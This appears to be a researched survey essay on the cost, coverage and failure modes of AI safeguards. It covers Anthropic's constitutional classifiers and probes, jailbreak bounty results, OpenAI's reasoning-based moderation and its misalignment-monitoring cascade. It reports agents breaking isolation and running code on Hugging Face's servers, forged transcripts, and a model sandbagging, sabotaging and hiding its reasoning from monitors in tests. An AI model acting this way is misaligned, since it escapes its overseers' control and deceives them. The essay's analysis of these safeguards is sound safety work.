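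At the looser setting, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users (0.56%). The language models flagged at most three, though they judged each session as a whole instead of scoring every token.

This accuracy depended on far more labelling than the Gemini study used. Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled passages, and results were still improving at that size. A language model judged each passage in several steps, so labelling is a larger fixed cost than training the probe. Probes trained with one label per session were much worse at locating harm than those trained with a label for each passage.

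The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when attacks the probe flagged by the end of the response were counted as blocked. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone trying to evade it.

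## Anthropic's classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier that reads only text can guard any hosted model, and a developer can retrain it without changing the model. Anthropic preferred this approach to data filtering as its main defence against CBRN misuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor a year later. The successor uses far less computation and may also be harder to break, though the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker than the published figures suggest.

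### From written rules to a trained classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that sorts subjects into permitted and forbidden. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model trained without refusals writes requests and answers on every listed subject, and another model removes any remaining refusals. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless conversations from contractors. The permitted subjects help limit false positives because the classifier learns from them where the boundary lies. When a new threat appears, the team edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

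The first system used two classifiers, both fine-tuned Claude models. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier estimates, at every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as Claude writes it, but they may see something harmful before it stops. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, this happened in 117 (1.17%).

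### The prototype and the practical version

The first paper covers two systems, and its best-known results come from different ones. Human testers attacked a prototype with CBRN rules and classifiers as large as the model they guarded. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. About 183 active testers worked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, and blocking that much makes a system hard to get past.

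The practical version used smaller classifiers, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with synthetic jailbreaks instead of human attackers. Anthropic reported that the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000), which was not statistically significant. Applying the same method to the full CBRN rules blocked more harmless requests, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

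The practical version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This figure is an estimate from Anthropic's prices, and it is possible to reproduce it. The average conversation in the team's sample had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million tokens read:

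- Guarded model: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 ≈ $67,100 per million conversations.
- Classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 ≈ $15,900 per million conversations.
- Overhead: 15,900 ÷ 67,100 ≈ 23.7%.

Input makes up most of the total, so the result depends mainly on Haiku's price relative to Sonnet's. The same classifiers would add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system guarded by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed participants whether each answer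 was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging requests and answers separately. A classifier that checks an answer without the question can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one. Attacks that exploit this tend to make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this reassuring, because the wide gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces capability less.

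Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and found 2 in 226,000 attempts against this one. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if the attack gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier took 50% more computation because a Haiku-sized model also had to read the output.

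The team next put a smaller classifier in front of a new exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The new exchange classifier alone would have cut it by a factor of 3, so adding the smaller classifier accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts.

The final system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guarded model. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

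| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe with Haiku 4.5 classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

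Training this probe was awkward because each example has one label for the whole conversation, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token t by

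wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and the sum covers the whole conversation. A token with a score of 2 counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can then rate the harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm is heavily penalised. The averaging prevents one odd word from causing a flag.

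On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers.

The statistics of averaging explain why. If two scores have random errors of equal variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the variance of their average is

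σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two scores removes only 5% of the variance when their correlation is 0.9, but 25% when it is 0.5. The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

They don't establish what causes the difference. One plausible reason is that the separate classifiers are both small models reading the same text, so the same disguise may get past both. Claude has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer, and the probe reads the activations where that happens. But in their own experiments, Oldfield and colleagues found that using a model's original activations helped only slightly, so the probe may help mainly because it draws on a larger model.

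In production, the final score for a suspicious exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, so a high probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score. On the test exchanges, a cascade of this kind outperformed the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation. The reduction was smaller on live traffic, where 5.5% of exchanges went on to the classifier, cutting its work about 18-fold.

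### Roughly 1% of the guarded model's cost

The comparison gives the final system's cost as 3.5% of the old classifiers' cost, which is easy to misread as 3.5% of the cost of running Claude. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the guarded model, as in the first paper, the new overhead is

0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

This assumes that the old system's share was the same in both papers. It may have differed, because the version in the comparison guarded a different model and used a smaller output classifier.

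Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4. This appears to match the estimate, but Opus 4's list price per token was five times Sonnet's, so the same safeguards would add about 5% to the cost of Sonnet if prices reflect computation. A direct calculation gives a lower figure. Having Haiku 4.5 read 5.5% of the conversations in the 2025 sample, at $1 per million tokens, would add 1.6% to the cost of Sonnet 4.5, and having it read all of them would add about 30%.

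The overhead is therefore probably between 1% and a few per cent, depending on the guarded model, and in any case well below the original 23.7%. These estimates leave out server delays, which accounted for far more of the overhead of Reflection AI's probe than its arithmetic did. Anthropic has published no comparable measurement.

### Refusals fell by a third

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That calculation uses 0.38% as the original rate, but 0.38 is the percentage-point increase in refusals in a small sample, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. In the successor paper's comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of production traffic and the new one 0.050%, a drop of 32%. The final system's probe saved computation, but the system refused a larger share of traffic than the two before it.

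Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the researchers measured the final system's rate in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a safeguard scores live traffic without acting on it.

Per billion requests, the rates work out as follows:

| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730,000 |
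| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380,000 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 360,000 |
| Probe with Haiku 4.5 classifier | 0.050% | 500,000 |

Some of those refusals are correct. If one request in 100,000 were harmful and the final system caught every one, 10,000 of its 500,000 refusals would be correct and the other 490,000 would block harmless requests.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The final system's vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the old one's, but it rests on a single discovery. If testers find vulnerabilities at random and at a steady rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution. When the observed count is 1, the 95% interval for the expected count runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 198 gives the interval per thousand attempts, and the same method works for the other systems:

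| System | Found | Attempts | 95% interval per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe with Haiku 4.5 classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The last interval includes the old system's rate of 0.0187. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in these two systems combined, and the final system received 22% of the attempts. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the final system would account for at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with either a large improvement or no improvement.

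Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the newer systems about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading the question and answer together helps, but not that the probe version is stronger than the other two.

The attempts also weren't independent, since one tester may send thousands while developing a single attack, so the real uncertainty is larger. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably led to better attacks on the later systems, in which case the raw rates understate the improvement.

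### What experts found outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several universal jailbreaks that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in earlier versions. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. The government testers had much more help than an ordinary attacker, including the classifiers' scores.

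In 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that took months to develop and then produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. A vulnerability rate measured on human attempts is a poor guide to the risk from attackers who can automate their attempts at that price. Because such an attack generates very many blocked requests, the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic as well as judging each exchange.

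Faulty software can also defeat a good classifier. During the first bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Hosted models and listed subjects

The classifiers protect only models that Anthropic or a partner hosts, and only against misuse involving the subjects in their rules. Anthropic first deployed them with Claude Opus 4, describing their target as "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company deliberately did not target many lesser misuses. Anthropic's bounty programme had by then found one universal jailbreak, which the company patched after paying the finder $25,000.

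Each new subject needs its own rules, examples and tests. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic built a separate classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which supplied a list of warning signs it could share outside government. On a few hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. After deployment, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second check, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, cleared them.

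None of these classifiers would detect a model deleting a customer's files or cheating on a task. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a constitution could also cover misaligned behaviour, but their experiments tested only misuse by people.

### Fable 5 and a much wider net

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, was a much more capable model with a broader set of classifiers. They covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, a fixed cost that the 1% figure leaves out. A flagged request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually got a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

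Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counted requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and one request triggered the switch in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests, five times the earlier rate.

The classifiers burden some users much more than the average user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch models on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had also restricted some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. It estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic, but after complaints it made the restriction visible and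 told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

In early tests, an outside bounty for the cybersecurity classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Researchers at Amazon later found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. After learning of it, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

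Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The bypass was apparently minor, but it took the product off the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, which makes the model less useful to programmers.

Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. It rewrote the biology rules with advice from outside experts, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology requests. Users can now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted. With Fable 5.1, interventions by the cybersecurity classifiers fell by about 60% per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. *Made with Fable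 5.1* attributes this partly to the model now being allowed to look for vulnerabilities, so some of the drop comes from looser rules rather than a more accurate classifier. Vetted professionals can apply for versions with fewer restrictions.

The classifiers still cause problems for users of Fable 5.2. They check files, web pages and stored memory as well as messages, so text that a user never wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company charges for some requests blocked before Claude has written anything, including those flagged for biology, to deter repeated attacks. A biologist may therefore be charged when a classifier wrongly blocks a harmless question.

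Checking one exchange at a time also misses harm spread across many exchanges. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case in which the individual requests could look like legitimate biology, but Anthropic acted because of the overall pattern. To look for such patterns, Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers whose data it had not previously retained. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It has since developed a system that stores the data on customers' own cloud servers.

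## OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning and actions

Anthropic's classifiers learn from examples generated from written rules, so changing the rules means retraining the classifiers. OpenAI's monitor Safety Reasoner, which the company described in October 2025, is a language model that reads a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. Staff can therefore revise a policy in less time than it takes to retrain a classifier. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching those of human experts.

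Running a reasoning model on everything would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI first runs small classifiers for subjects such as biology and self-harm. These miss little relevant content but may flag a lot that is harmless. Safety Reasoner reviews what they flag and sorts each answer into detailed categories, which determine how the system responds.

OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version in two sizes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares it with the internal tool and with general-purpose models:

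| Model | Every policy correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. The model receives several policies at once and scores only if it gets all of them right. With five policies and independent errors, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would score about 47%. The special training mattered more than size. It raised the smaller model's score by 11.5 points, while the larger released model scores only 2.7 points higher than the trained smaller one.

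Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still perform better than Safety Reasoner, so OpenAI suggests considering one for more complex risks. Safety Reasoner's main advantage is therefore that OpenAI can quickly change the rules it applies.

### What 16% of total compute means

OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The company often launches a product with strict policies and a lot of safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

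OpenAI didn't define "total". If it means all the compute the product used, 16 of every 100 units went to safety reasoning, which is an overhead of 19% (16 ÷ 84) on everything else.

OpenAI still uses a safety reasoner with Astra. OpenAI says that in some higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. These safeguards address misuse, and their cost adds to that of the newer monitoring for misbehaviour.

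### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did serious harm that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this to training runs in May, when agents it had meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages in a shared software store. They also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant it was.

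OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests. One was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for answers elsewhere, and on July 11 they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI's security alert came eight days later, on July 19, and was about suspicious activity in its own systems.

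OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of their traffic went unmonitored. But the company did not monitor every evaluation in which models used tools, so its coverage of coding traffic did not help in this case.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. He concludes that the incident is no evidence against monitoring, because the monitoring wasn't running. His conclusion is fair, but the estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI used findings from its investigation of the incident to improve the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour.

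Reviewing the records afterwards was also expensive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the safety organisation Redwood Research. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. That is about $300 per transcript for some 1,300 transcripts, although the money also paid for analysing 1.2 million file fragments from the message board.

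The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. According to Henry, METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A monitor therefore needs records that the model can't alter.

### Four layers of monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's new monitoring cascade: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. People respond after these layers.

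The probes run on every token the model generates. The later layers examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards.

In August OpenAI set two time limits. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

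An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. A response after an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to extend their access, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the monitoring covers all internal tool use. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it added a similar system for customers that can automatically pause or end a conversation.

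The customer system does not cover the Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through another interface have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check each one but can't connect them or pause the conversation. The system also runs alongside the agent instead of holding back each action, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes.

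### Twenty per cent, and who pays

In August, OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. The probes need almost no arithmetic, so the later monitoring layers must account for nearly all of the overhead. By the 2N rule, 20% would provide enough compute for a reviewer as large as the monitored model to read a fifth of the tokens, or for one a fifth of the size to read them all, leaving none for the reviewer's own reasoning.

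The figure is surprisingly close to the 16% for safety reasoning once both are in the same form:

| | Safety reasoning, 2025 | Misalignment monitoring, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | Up to 16% of total compute | Roughly 20% of monitored inference |
| Overhead on the other compute | 19% | 20% |
| Share of the combined compute | 16% | 17% |
| Where it applied | Some product launches | Internal training, evaluations and use of Astra, with tools |
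| Main danger | Misuse | Misbehaviour |

The similarity doesn't show which system costs more in dollars, because the two percentages apply to different pools of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to the company's total compute if that share were a tenth, and 10% if it were half.

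Before OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra, a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, because it came from internal research. OpenAI says the extension has a "significant compute cost", but in its launch statement it did not give a percentage or say whether prices cover the cost.

### What a two-week pause costs

OpenAI also lost time to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which it used to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

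Monitoring accounts for only part of the delay. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on September 3, but outsiders cannot tell how late that was without an original release date.

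The value of idle computing is easier to estimate. If a company spends R a year on research computing and a share f of it stands idle for t weeks, the loss is

idle cost = R × f × t ÷ 52

OpenAI has not published these inputs for the pause, but Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 gives a sense of scale. Leaving all of that computing idle for two weeks would cost about $158 million, and leaving a quarter of it idle would cost about $39 million. In the earlier example, monitoring a quarter of Anthropic's inference cost $135 million a year, so a long pause could cost as much as a year of monitoring.

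Such a calculation probably overstates the loss from idle processors, since OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and could use the processors for other work. But it also leaves out engineers' time, delayed revenue and any advantage competitors gained. OpenAI says only that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Shorter reasoning, with less evidence in it

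The monitoring depends heavily on models writing out their reasoning, and Astra does this less than its predecessor. OpenAI tested Astra with an evaluation suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In each test, Astra does a task and a monitor answers a question about how Astra did it, such as whether a planted hint influenced the answer or Astra cheated on a coding problem.

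The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

The monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it was given only the chain of thought. It also scored lower on Astra when given both the chain of thought and the actions. It scored higher on Astra when given only the actions, but a higher score does not always mean safer behavior. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily.

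Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When the two models write equally long reasoning, the gap largely closes on several tests but not all. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. A monitor reading that reasoning would find no obvious sign that the opinion had influenced the answer.

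Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. On a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

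The institute also tested the models without written reasoning. Astra solved half of the competition mathematics problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, while Sol solved half at 3.6 minutes. Some of these problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. If the increase is real, Astra can do much more than Sol without producing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

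### When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors

OpenAI then instructed Astra to misbehave, and in many tests to hide it as well. The results depend heavily on what the monitor could see:

| Task | Monitor sees only reasoning | Monitor sees reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's internal services | Astra evades it far more often than Sol | A specialised monitor misses almost nothing |
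| Escape a restricted workspace | Astra can evade it, especially at low reasoning effort | No successful evasion |
| Attack a planted target | Catches fewer attacks once Astra knows about the monitor | Catches every successful attack |
| Deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge | Catches under 11% when Astra tries to hide it | The first production layer catches almost none |
| Secretly solve hard mathematics problems | – | Always detects the extra work |

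The mathematics result is the most encouraging because the problems required written reasoning, which Astra could not disguise. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. But a model could use its chain of thought for only the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task, so the risk may be broader.

Monitoring actions doesn't help much with deliberate failure, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. Astra lowered its score on the WMDP questions from 84.8% to 68.9% when instructed to. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. If a model did this in a real safety test, the company could release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

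In the sabotage tests, the production system also sometimes detected a problem but gave it too low a priority to page the security team. Such a system can have a good detection rate and still fail to stop the model in time.

OpenAI replies that the worrying results come largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. This matters because the ability to hide misconduct does little harm in a model that isn't inclined to misbehave. But monitorability also fell in the health and coding tests, which were not adversarial.

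Some evidence also suggests that Astra evades monitoring without being told to. In one version of the test with the planted target, OpenAI told Astra to attack and said that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not tell it to evade the monitor. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor missed attacks it would otherwise have caught. Part of the case for Astra's good behaviour also depends on its reasoning. For example, OpenAI excluded tasks where the model had said it suspected it was being tested.

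### Recurrent depth

Around the time of Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a network processes the same text several times before it produces a token. The technique allows a model to do more of its reasoning in its activations, which a monitor of written reasoning can't read.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, warned that OpenAI or its competitors might extend the technique until models did nearly all their reasoning this way. He pointed out that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also worried about what would happen if OpenAI pushed the technique further.

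Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad news if true, was reassured that the change was smaller than he had assumed. He still urged companies not to go further in this direction until they have better tools for understanding models.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has greater control over its reasoning, but it is confident that changes in the architecture aren't the cause. It is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, such as the accidental penalty that made a Google model mention its cheating less often. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and it rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning.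 That correlation doesn't settle the dispute, because recurrent depth could itself improve that ability.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing" because models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without it. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, which would make pauses like the one in August more common.

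### Paying to keep reasoning readable

Longer reasoning usually gives a monitor more evidence, and models have less control over it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined how monitorability changes with the computing a model uses while answering, with reinforcement learning, and with pretraining. A developer can make a model easier to monitor by having it reason for longer than the task requires. The extra computing this takes is called the monitorability tax.

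Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and monitoring adds 20%. If the developer doubles the reasoning, the costs, in units of one generated token, are:

| | Normal reasoning | Doubled reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Monitoring at 20% | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 1,800 | 3,000 |

The total rises by 67%, and users wait longer. The additional 1,200 units are four times what monitoring originally required, so a developer that counts only the monitor could badly underestimate the resources needed for readable reasoning.

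Using a smaller model that reasons for longer may reduce the tax. If a model half the size needs three times as many tokens for the same result, it uses 50% more compute by the 2N rule. If it needs only twice as many, the compute is the same and the monitor has twice as much text to read.

Raising the effort setting doesn't guarantee that the model will write out its reasoning. In some successful attacks on the planted target, Astra wrote no reasoning even at the highest effort settings once it knew that a monitor was reading. OpenAI is therefore also looking at monitors that rely on activations, and at training models to confess to misconduct. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit in its account of Astra.

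## Cost, coverage and failure compared

OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, and EleutherAI's filter added 0.83% to the compute for one training run. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because monitoring uses more compute with every token it covers and the filter only had to run once.

In the table below, "measured" marks a figure that the developers or researchers published, including their own estimates. "Converted" marks a figure calculated from published ones. "Missing" means the accounts of the case give no number.

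| Case and stage | Fixed cost | Per-use cost and its base | Lost ability or blocked requests | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's filter (data) | 0.83% of training FLOPs (measured); 18% of training chip time (converted) | None | 0.1 to 1.7 points on MMLU (measured) | Documents in the prompt supply the missing facts |
| Anthropic's filter (data) | Missing | None | No significant drop (measured) | Two-thirds of the tested weapons knowledge remains (converted) |
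| InstructGPT's reinforcement learning (weights) | 1.6% of pretraining compute (converted); labour missing | None | Lower reading and translation scores, largely recovered (measured) | A model can learn to please its grader |
| Removable parts (weights) | 5% to 6% of pretraining compute (measured) | About 6% of generation for each active GRAM module (converted) | 38% compute penalty in neighbouring subjects (measured) | Retraining on 92 million tokens restored biology (measured) |
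| Steering at one layer (activations) | About one H100-second to find a vector (converted); testing missing | 0.00006% of generation (converted) | Grows with strength; no single figure | Even random vectors weakened refusals, with 2% to 27% compliance (measured) |
| Gemini's probes (activations) | Missing | Under 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier (measured); production cost missing | 0.7% of short harmless prompts flagged (measured) | Missed 42.5% of disguised attacks (measured) |
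| Anthropic's newer classifiers (inputs and outputs) | Missing | Roughly 1% of running Claude Opus 4 (measured) | 0.05% of production requests refused (measured) | Automated attacks: one broke Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 (measured) |
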